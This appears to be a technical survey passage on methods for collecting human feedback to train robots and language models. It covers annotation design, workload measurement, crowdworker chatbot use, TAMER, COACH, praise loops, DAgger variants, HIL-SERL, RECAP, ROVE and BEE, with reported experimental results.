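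| Rating | Marks a clip as bad, average or good | A whole number | Trains a reward model |
| Visual marking | Deselects irrelevant objects that a detector has outlined | Corner coordinates of the remaining boxes | Gives the policy a map of the important areas |
| Key moments | Marks the important points in a clip | Their time steps | Gives the policy intermediate goals |

A label of (0.5, 0.5) trains the reward model to give both clips the same reward. That is right if the person thinks the clips are equally good, but not if the person can't tell which is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a "can't tell" option and left those answers out of training. An interface that offers only "equal" records both answers the same way, and later processing can't separate them.

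### Instructions, calibration and checks

Even a simple task needs detailed instructions. Uni-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose the walking robot that moved further to the right while using little energy. Its instructions specified that a robot that covered more ground while falling over should not win, and explained what to do if both robots were about to fall. For the Atari games, annotators also had to play for at least ten minutes before labelling.

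Yuan and colleagues measured how much this preparation helped on a task where a simulated car turns left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips, and five crowdworkers labelled 100 clips under each of three conditions. Agreement with the experts was lowest when crowdworkers saw only the task description. It rose when they also saw five expert labels with explanations, and reached 98% when the researchers also discarded labels from anyone who did badly on a small set of expert-labelled clips.

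That figure partly reflects the method, since the filter removes people who disagree with the experts. The instructions also settled most of the difficult questions in advance. On the driving tasks, they ranked safety above speed and specified how large a speed difference should count. Such rules make labels more consistent partly by replacing the annotators' priorities with the researchers'. This is fine when the researchers know what they want, but it defeats the purpose of a study of what ordinary people want.

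Across three driving tasks, agents trained on these labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for agents trained on a carefully hand-written reward and 63% for agents trained on labels that a program derived from that reward.

Designers can also teach people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten participants to judge clips by partial return and ten to judge them by regret, and compared both groups with ten untrained people. Both kinds of training changed the answers as intended, but only the labels based on regret produced good agents more often than labels from untrained people. When participants then judged clips from a different game, only the training in partial return still had an effect. Those trained in regret also reported more trouble focusing, so the harder method may have tired them. Changing only the wording of the question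 had a smaller and less consistent effect.

RLHF-Blender proposes testing annotators on clips with a known reward to estimate the reliability parameter β. A single test at the start could miss changes caused by fatigue or practice, so the sampler can return to these clips during the session. It can also show the same clip twice to check whether the person gives the same answer.

### Measuring workload

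The usual measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate how mentally demanding, physically demanding and rushed the task was, how hard they had to work, how frustrated they felt, and how well they think they did. This last scale is reversed, so a higher number always means a heavier load. In the unweighted version, called Raw TLX, the overall score is the average of the six ratings.

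Studies rate workload on scales of different lengths, so their scores are often not directly comparable. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) used a 7-point scale, and *Synthetic TLX* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 100. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) used a 21-point scale to compare two ways of guiding a robot swarm. Average workload was 11.87 when people steered a helper robot directly and 9.66 when the helper handled more of the detailed movement itself.

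If a new interface raises mental demand from 3 to 6 and lowers frustration from 6 to 3, the average score stays the same, but annotators may tire sooner. Researchers should therefore report all six ratings, along with the time taken and the error rate. They should also vary the order in which participants try the interfaces, as *Synthetic TLX* did with its task conditions, so that practice and fatigue don't bias the comparison.

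### When annotators use chatbots

Annotators asked for written feedback can have a chatbot write it, and the agent then learns from another model's output instead of the human feedback the researchers paid for. Collecting feedback as clicks on video clips mostly avoids this problem.

Xu and Malkin (2026) summarise early estimates of AI use in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. One study estimated that 33–46% of workers summarising texts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used chatbots. In another, 34% of online survey participants said they had used one. A third estimated that AI had written about 30% of the open-ended answers in surveys conducted after ChatGPT's release.

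Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm who had used a chatbot. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of this may have been organised fraud.

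The suspected chatbot answers were longer (a median of 31 words, compared with 12) and more alike. They also expressed different views. A request for drone operators to delete personal data appeared in 11% of them, compared with 30% of the other answers. The participants who submitted them did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67% answering correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Discarding only their written answers would therefore leave careless clicks in the data.

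Countermeasures had mixed results:

- Asking people not to use AI reduced suspected use on Prolific from 4 people in 50 to none, a difference small enough to be chance.
- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to roughly 28%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Some seem to have disabled the block.
- Screening out fast answers would not have helped, because suspected chatbot users took longer than the others.
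- Asking people whether they had used AI caught some on Mechanical Turk, but nobody on Prolific admitted it.

Many researchers may not notice when crowdworkers submit answers written by chatbots. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written answers reported seeing this. Some of the others may have prevented it or never checked for it.

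The best-supported precautions are to choose the platform carefully and to record typing and pasting, with participants' consent. Recording will work less well against AI agents that operate a web browser and fill in the form. Xu and Malkin found no participants using such agents in 2025. When they tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, so an explicit question about AI use is worth including.

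## Scores, approval buttons and marked passages

When someone watching a robot presses a "good" button, a program has to determine which action the person meant and what value to assign to the press. Treating presses as ordinary rewards and training the robot to collect as many as possible often fails with real trainers. Two early methods avoid this problem in different ways.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

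*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, in which an agent learns to predict the signal a person would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. The agent doesn't add up future signals, because the trainer has presumably already considered the action's consequences.

In the original version, the prediction is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. When the person gives a signal, the weights change:

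new weights = old weights + step size × (signal − prediction) × features

If the prediction was 0.2 and the person gives +1, the agent will predict higher scores for similar actions next time. Silence changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away. The agent usually doesn't need random exploration, because punishing an action lowers its predicted score until another action has a higher one, and the agent then tries that action.

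People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, which matters when the agent acts quickly. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a press was equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. An action that regularly follows a good one still gets some of its praise.

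Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. Once the trainers had done two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game, while one algorithm that learned from the game's own score needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. TAMER gave agents a fast start, but the best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to agents with high-dimensional input.

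### COACH: comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour

TAMER treats feedback as a fixed judgment of an action in a given state. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback that way. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, and scored each step on a slider from −50 to +50. The dog's moves were scripted. In the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, it cut through the forbidden squares, took an acceptable detour or took the best route. In the third round, it took the detour for every group.

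The first step of that detour earned an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been acceptable, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The last two groups differed significantly from the first but not from each other. Whether people praised or punished the step depended on whether it improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human feedback resembles an advantage, and built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on that idea. Its basic update is the policy-gradient rule with the person's feedback in place of a computed advantage.

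Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Its advantage falls to about −1 once the agent nearly always takes the best action. The best action's advantage shrinks from 2 towards 0 as the agent adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it.

If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In theory, a trainer can add the same amount of praise to every action in a state without affecting this result. Real feedback fits the theory only roughly. When a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, so participants in that group should have given about 0, but they gave −18.3. They seem to have been comparing the dog's behaviour with the ideal route as well as with its past behaviour.

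The main demonstration used a wheeled robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds. To allow for reaction time, COACH applied each press to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For an ordinary press of +1 or −1, the weight halved with about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For a special +4 press, it halved with every nearly four minutes, so a single press could reinforce a whole manoeuvre.

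With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones, but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. TAMER also forgot a behaviour it had learned. Many rapid presses had taught the robot to stay still near a ball, but one more press for staying still made it drive forward. This happened because the rapid presses had added up to a large number, and the single press pulled TAMER's prediction down towards 1. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely. However, the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who presumably knew what kind of feedback COACH needed.

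*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes an unrelated method from 2015, also called COACH, that learns from advice on how to correct an action.

### Praise loops

Suppose a designer gives the presses to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards. The algorithm has a discount factor of 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. The robot is one step from its goal and would earn 3 for reaching it, which would end the task. It could instead walk in circles, because its trainer gives an average of +0.5 per step for moving nicely. An endless circle is worth

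0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

so the robot circles. With a discount factor of 0.99 the circle is worth 50. With no discounting its value is infinite, and no reward for finishing could compete. Finishing is the better choice only if the discount factor is below about 0.83.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. They found that 45 gave more praise than punishment and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they punished even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

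They then trained new agents to maximise the praise predicted by reward models learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. The new agents collected more predicted praise than successful agents did, and all five that the researchers watched went round in circles.

Those trainers had been teaching agents that considered only the next signal, so the trainers had no reason to avoid loops. In a second experiment, 42 people each taught a robot to cross a small grid, using one of five discount factors. They could see the robot circling and respond. Those whose robots had high discount factors punished more, but success still fell as the discount factor rose. Thirty-five of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop.

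People can create reward loops even when they don't give too much praise overall. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to score single steps by different virtual dogs on a path beside a garden. Praise and punishment balanced almost exactly, yet the scores from 36 of the 39 people created a loop. Many praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn treats by pacing back and forth.

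Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner which actions are right, and don't intend it as a reward for the learner to maximise. The participants knew how dogs respond to treats. Of the 39, 25 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two praises than nothing.

People also keep praising an agent after it has learned the task. In another experiment, a dog behaved perfectly for seven days in a row, and people still gave its correct steps about +0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average total for one six-step loop had fallen until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but other loops with positive totals could have remained.

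Designers have several ways to prevent praise loops:

- **Ignore future praise.** TAMER in effect uses a discount factor of 0, so a loop can't accumulate value. The cost is that the trainer has to teach every step. If something blocks the usual path, the agent has no idea of the goal that would help it find another.
- **Don't let the task end.** The agent can treat reaching the goal as a move back to the start, so that finishing no longer cuts off future praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that this made success largely independent of the discount factor, as long as it was below 1. Agents that looked far ahead also coped better when the environment changed. But the grid had only 30 squares, and praise caused trouble again when the agent could no longer plan almost perfectly.
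- **Change what the trainer does.** The trainer can praise only arrival at the goal, or punish steps backwards enough to cancel the praise for steps forwards. Both go against how people naturally teach.
- **Interpret the signal differently.** COACH treats it as an advantage. Ho and colleagues also describe a learner that treats praise as evidence about which action the teacher considers correct.

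Subtracting a constant so that every score is negative would also remove the loops. But in a task where the agent should keep going as long as possible, such as balancing a pole, it would then get the highest total score by failing quickly.

### Numerical ratings

Ratings of recorded clips avoid the reaction-time problem, because the person knows what they are scoring. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, which uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each rating class, predicts each clip's total reward, and ranks the clips by those predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its rating.

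If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change only in whole-number steps, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 replaces them with smoothed ranks. For example, predicted totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 get ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

An earlier rating method needed the designer to set boundaries between the classes, and it pushed all clips in a class towards the same total. R4 doesn't need boundaries, so people can add a class when they see something worse than anything before. In the human study, if the scale started at 0, they could rate such a clip −1.

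Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both. They chose their own scales, with between 4 and 12 classes. The researchers trained separate reward models for each person, using 100 ratings per task. Agents trained with R4 earned an average of 1,410 on the hopping task, compared with 724 for the earlier method, and they also did better with the arm. Agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

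Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 out of 7, excluding the first three, who took part before the researchers introduced the survey. Nobody gave preference labels, so the study can't show that rating is easier than comparing. R4 matched or beat preference-based methods on six simulated tasks, but a program supplied the feedback for those tasks.

R4 works well despite random errors in the ratings. On one task, it did about as well when 80% of the simulated ratings were shifted up or down by one class as the earlier method did when 10% were shifted. With random errors, it can still recover the right order of clips as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

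Scale drift can violate that condition. As people come to expect more of an agent, they may give a clumsy early attempt 4 out of 5 and a better attempt 3 a week later, so their errors correlate with the agent's progress. The human study didn't test for drift, since participants rated a fixed set of clips. Scales also differ between people, so pooling raw ratings would treat one person's 5 as equal to another's, even if one scale stops at 5 and the other at 12.

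### Good and bad labels without pairs

For language models, the simplest score is a mark of good or bad on a single answer, such as a thumbs up from a user. DPO can't use these marks directly because it needs two answers to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't need paired answers.

KTO scores an answer as DPO does, by how much more probable it has become since training began. It compares this score with a reference point, an estimate of the average score of the model's own answers. Training pushes the scores of good answers above the reference point and those of bad answers below it, and the designer can weight the two kinds differently. As in COACH, the model learns from how an answer compares with its usual behaviour. However, a mark on a whole answer doesn't show which part deserved it.

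### Marks on passages

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight passages they liked or disliked in a model's answers and tick reasons from a list. The model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had answered difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. It then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produced a preference label favouring the new version of the answer over the previous one.

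In the earlier example about boiling water on Everest, a person could mark the false claim that it boils at 100 °C and tick a reason such as inaccuracy. The model would correct that passage and keep the confident tone. The original and corrected answers would then differ mainly in accuracy, so a learner would be much less likely to learn that people prefer a confident tone.

The 277 marked answers yielded 1,303 such pairs. Annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose the better of two answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked passages. Marking passages added only 9% to the time, probably because annotators had to read both answers closely in either case.

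Four people then compared answers from the trained models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, the system used for chess ratings:

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Ordinary choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
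| A sample of the step-by-step edits | 277 | 1620 |
| All step-by-step edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The full method scored 169 points higher than ordinary choices, so its answers should win about 73% of the time. The estimate of the gap is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. The step-by-step edits didn't score significantly higher than the final rewrites alone, so most of the gain seems to come from learning from a rewritten answer.

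CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test whether Llama could improve its answers by rewriting them without human marks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the marks.

Nearly identical pairs can also make training unstable. DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, but both probabilities can fall in the process. When the answers share most of their words, lowering the probability of the worse one can also lower that of the better one. Training with DPO sometimes collapsed on the step-by-step edits, so the researchers used a related loss designed for similar pairs.

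Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones, whereas people in the button experiments gave too much praise. A reward that simply subtracted a point for each disliked passage would therefore favour short answers, which contain less to dislike.

When several people marked the same answers, they agreed moderately on which of two was better, but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark. Nobody had to mark every fault, so they may have marked different passages without disagreeing, and one person might have accepted another's marks if asked. A learner therefore shouldn't treat unmarked text as approved.

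## Demonstrations and human takeovers

A score measures how good an agent's action was, but the agent still has to find a better one. A person who demonstrates the task, or takes the controls when the agent goes wrong, supplies that better action. The simplest approach is to train the agent to copy it, but this works less well than one might expect.

### Why imitation drifts

Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, much as supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce the tokens in example text. It doesn't account for how each action affects the next state.

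Suppose someone teaches lane-keeping by driving down the middle of the lane for an hour. The trained policy then makes a small steering error that puts the car half a metre to the left, where the demonstrator never drove. The policy has no examples of how to steer from there, so its next error is likely to be bigger and to take the car even further from the demonstrated path.

Suppose the policy gets 1% of steps wrong in states the demonstrator visited, and the task takes 100 steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, it would get one step wrong on average. If it never recovers from its first error, it gets 37 wrong on average. The standard worst-case bound is looser. The policy can leave the familiar states at any of T steps, each time with a probability of at most ε, and then get at most T steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most εT², so doubling the length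 of the task quadruples the bound. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 steps, which is the whole task.

### DAgger and HG-DAgger

In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects advice about the states the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the states it gets into.
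3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

The data now include states where the car is half a metre to the left, and the steering that brings it back. The worst-case bound falls to a constant times εT, where εT is 1 in the example. The constant measures how much damage a single error does if the expert acts perfectly from then on. It is small for a car drifting in its lane but can be as large as T for a car beside a cliff, in which case DAgger guarantees no more than plain imitation. Also, ε is now the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches, which may be harder to keep at 1%.

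People find DAgger's third step awkward. A driver steers partly by watching how the car responds, and can't easily name the right steering angle for a recorded moment. The robot also has to get into bad states under its own control so that a person can label them. Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) in 2019. In this method, a person watches the robot, decides when to take over, brings it back to a good state and then returns control. Only the actions the person takes while in control are added to the training data.

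HG-DAgger therefore learns nothing directly from periods when the person chose not to intervene, and it depends on when they step in. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, point out that people often take over after an error, so the correction starts with a recovery movement. A policy that imitates many such corrections may start making recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong.

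In one system, a headset shows the operator the robot's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds as a coloured trail in the room, and the operator takes over if the trail leads somewhere bad. During the takeover, the policy keeps computing plans, but the robot doesn't execute them. A program pairs each unexecuted plan with what the person did from the same position. Training then favours the person's action over the robot's plan, using a loss similar to the one for preference labels.

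On four tasks with a real robot arm, the researchers separated the effect of the preview from that of the pairs. Each policy learned from its original demonstrations plus five episodes with corrections. The figures below are success rates, each over 25 trials.

| Training method | When people took over | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Cook carrot | Put lemon in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Without preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
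| Imitation | With preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Imitation | Mixture | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Pairs | Without preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Pairs | With preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Pairs | Mixture | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Early takeovers alone didn't reliably help imitation, although policies trained on them made only about a tenth as many needless recovery movements. Imitation worked best with a mixture, perhaps because a robot needs to have seen recoveries to recover from its own errors. The same mixture ruined training on pairs, and the experiments don't establish why. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

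### Pushing a robot's arm

A person standing next to a robot can correct it by pushing its arm. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, so they gave way and then went back to the original plan. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues argued in 2017 that a push is evidence about what the person wants. If someone pushes the arm down towards the table, they probably want it to stay low for the rest of the task.

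In their method the reward is a weighted sum of features of the path, and the robot has to learn the weights. It bends its planned path to follow the push, and then updates:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The robot immediately replans with the new weights, so one push can change everything it does afterwards. In a user study, people got better performance with less effort from this robot than from one that only yielded when pushed.

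But people can't push along one feature at a time. Suppose the planned path scores 2 for closeness to the table and 5 for distance from a laptop. The person pushes the arm down, but their hand drifts sideways, and the bent path scores 4 on both. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on closeness to the table rises by 0.2, as intended, but the weight on distance from the laptop falls by 0.1, and the person will have to push again to undo that.

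In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues tested a version that guesses which single feature the person meant to change and updates only that one. People taught the robot better this way, especially when several features needed changing. But when a person means to change two features with one push, this version still updates only one. Neither version can learn from a push meant to correct something missing from the feature list, such as the noise the arm makes.

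### HIL-SERL: learning which human actions pay off

A policy that perfectly imitates a slow or clumsy operator will be slow and clumsy too. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which collects takeovers much as HG-DAgger does but uses them for reinforcement learning.

The central part is a Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward after a given action in a given state. Training pulls each estimate towards

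reward now + discount factor × estimated value of the policy's next action

Off-policy reinforcement learning can learn from actions chosen by either the robot or a person. It needs only a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state to estimate how much reward an action will lead to. The policy then learns to choose actions with high estimates. It can follow a person's action where that led to success, and choose a different action where that works better.

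The reward comes from a second network, which takes the camera images and outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. It learns from about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take about five minutes to collect. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer. As the robot practises, its own actions go into a separate buffer. When the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse (a knob pushed, pulled and twisted with one hand to move the arm), those actions go into both. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers, so the operator's actions make up a far larger share of the training batches than of the collected data.

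Operators step in often at first and less as the policy improves. They should avoid long takeovers that finish the task, because the value estimates then credit the robot's bad state before the takeover with the operator's success, and training can become unstable.

For comparison, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained policies by HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Some of the results, each over 100 trials:

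| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Hand over an object | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
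| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The gain in speed comes from the discount factor. If it is 0.98, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.36 and one 25 steps away is worth 0.60, so training rewards the policy for finishing sooner, which imitation learning does not do.

Takeovers mattered more than extra demonstrations on the precise tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the same algorithm inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, it never succeeded at any task. A person can't usefully take over in the middle of flipping an object in a pan, but demonstrations followed by practice were enough to reach 100% success on that task. Plain imitation of the flip succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

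Another group got much worse results from HIL-SERL. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL's public code on five tasks of their own, including unscrewing a bottle cap and inserting a plug. It succeeded between 0% and 16.7% of the time and did worse than HG-DAgger on every task. Their own method, which keeps the policy close to human actions but lets it optimise freely within that range, succeeded 91.7% to 100% of the time.

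It needed only 18 to 63 minutes of practice to reach 90%, so HIL-SERL may have had less time than its developers usually gave it. In both papers, though, the group running the test had developed the winning method, and a new user probably shouldn't expect the 100% figures.

### RECAP: labelling every action as good or bad

HIL-SERL trains a small network for one task, but many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need the probability of each action, but many of these models generate motions in a way that makes this probability hard to compute. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that doesn't need this probability.

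RECAP first trains a value function, a network that predicts from the scene how many steps remain until the task is done. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing, and a large negative number for failing, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps left. People only have to mark whether each attempt succeeded.

The program uses these predictions to compute an advantage for each stretch of behaviour. Suppose the network predicts that a half-folded shirt needs 100 more steps. If it predicts 70 more after the robot has worked for 20 steps, the robot has saved 10 steps and the advantage is +10. If the robot instead crumples a sleeve during those 20 steps and the new prediction is 95, the advantage is −15.

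Each stretch of data gets a label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The model receives the label as text in its input and trains by ordinary imitation on all the data, including bad attempts, so it learns what people and earlier policies did under each label. When the robot is deployed, the program always supplies the positive label, and the model produces the kind of action that accompanied that label in training.

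RECAP labels human corrections as positive whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts always correct well. But Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts are inconsistent, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find on its own, and leave refinement to practice.

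The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. After further demonstrations of each task and one or more rounds of practice, it folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and a varied pile of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

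It is unclear how much of this came from the takeovers, because no experiment ran the same task with and without them. Box assembly used 360 attempts with takeovers and 600 without in each of two rounds, and successes per hour doubled. T-shirt folding used no takeovers, and successes per hour still rose by 50%. In a third test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers, brought it to 97% success.

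### ROVE: when the takeover itself is bad

It is fairly safe to assume that people correct a simple arm with a gripper well. In *ROVE* (2026), the robotics company XPENG found that this assumption fails for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

A takeover there needs two people. A supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. An operator with a headset and motion-capture equipment looks through the robot's cameras and tries to match its pose with their own body and fingers. Then the supervisor switches control to the operator. The match is never perfect and the operator can't feel what the robot is touching, so even skilled operators begin by hesitating or pulling the hand back.

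ROVE therefore splits each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, which starts when the operator makes steady progress. Like RECAP, ROVE gives a reward of −1 per step, but it also subtracts 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. This gives everything before that point, including the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, about as low a value as a failed attempt, while the recovery keeps its normal value.

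Averaging over mixed data would still make the value function's estimates too low. Suppose half the recorded attempts from some position finish in 20 steps and half take 100. The average value is −60, so even a mediocre attempt looks good by comparison. ROVE penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high. If the ratio is 9 to 1, the value is −28, close to the better attempts, and a slow recovery gets a negative advantage. The policy then learns from labelled data as in RECAP, except that human actions are labelled positive only if their advantage is high enough. The value function also learns from videos of people doing the task with their own hands.

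The robot had two tasks, erasing marks from a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. Training with HG-DAgger, which imitated every takeover, made the robot hesitant and less successful at both tasks than training on demonstrations alone. With ROVE, success on the whiteboard task rose from 45% to 80% over three rounds of practice and takeovers, and success on the toaster task rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. Each policy was tested in only 20 whiteboard trials and 30 toaster trials.

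Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as part of the recovery, lowered success on the whiteboard by about 15 points, or three trials out of 20. The paper compares this variant's 50% with the full system's 80%, but the variant also looked further ahead when computing advantages, and that change alone cut success to 65%.

### BEE: trusting people joint by joint

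ROVE sorts good human actions from bad ones by when they happen. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *BEE* that a single correction can be reliable in one respect and arbitrary in another. Someone guiding a plug into a socket must get its sideways position right but can hold the arm's elbow in any of several ways.

BEE leaves the large vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the actions it proposes. A second network, the correction model, looks at the scene and the proposal and predicts how a person would change it. For each dimension of the action, usually one joint of the arm, it gives an average correction and a standard deviation. The small network tries to maximise reward while keeping this quantity below a limit:

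average over dimensions of ( (action − predicted human action) / standard deviation )²

Suppose the robot's action differs from the predicted human action by 3 degrees at each of two joints. If people's corrections vary by 1 degree at the first joint and 3 degrees at the second, the first difference contributes 9 to the total and the second contributes 1. The robot therefore has to stay close to the predicted human action at the first joint but may look for something better at the second. In the experiments, people's corrections for plugging in a phone charger varied about three times as much at the least consistent joint as at the most consistent one.

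All methods started from the same model and had the same budget of robot data (about 20 episodes of corrections and a fixed number of practice attempts). Across three real tasks and a simulated one, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the unchanged model and 57.5% for a similar method that simply replaces the model's proposals with human actions. People also took over for fewer steps, 30.5% compared with 49.0%. The largest gain was on hanging up a bag of snacks, which the original model never managed and BEE did 85% of the time. A version that treated all dimensions alike did far worse on this task.

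Consistent corrections can still be wrong. If every operator makes the same mistake, perhaps because the camera angle misleads them all, the correction model will predict it with confidence and BEE will make the robot follow that prediction. The predictions are also less reliable where there are few corrections to learn from.

### Control devices and the errors they cause

Much of what looks like human error in these studies comes from the device used to control the robot. The simplest way to teach a robot arm is hand-guiding, in which the person holds the arm and moves it through the task. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared hand-guiding with using a joystick and hand gestures, and found hand-guiding generally the easiest and most efficient, especially when parts had to line up precisely.

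*A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022) found something similar with eight people and a two-armed assembly task. Hand-guiding gave smoother and shorter movements than a SpaceMouse, with less fiddling just before the part went in. People rated the SpaceMouse about twice as laborious, at 59 compared with 31. But during hand-guiding, the robot's force sensors also register the teacher's pushing, so a policy can't learn from those readings how hard to press. This is a serious loss for a task like inserting a memory card, where slightly too much force tilts the card.

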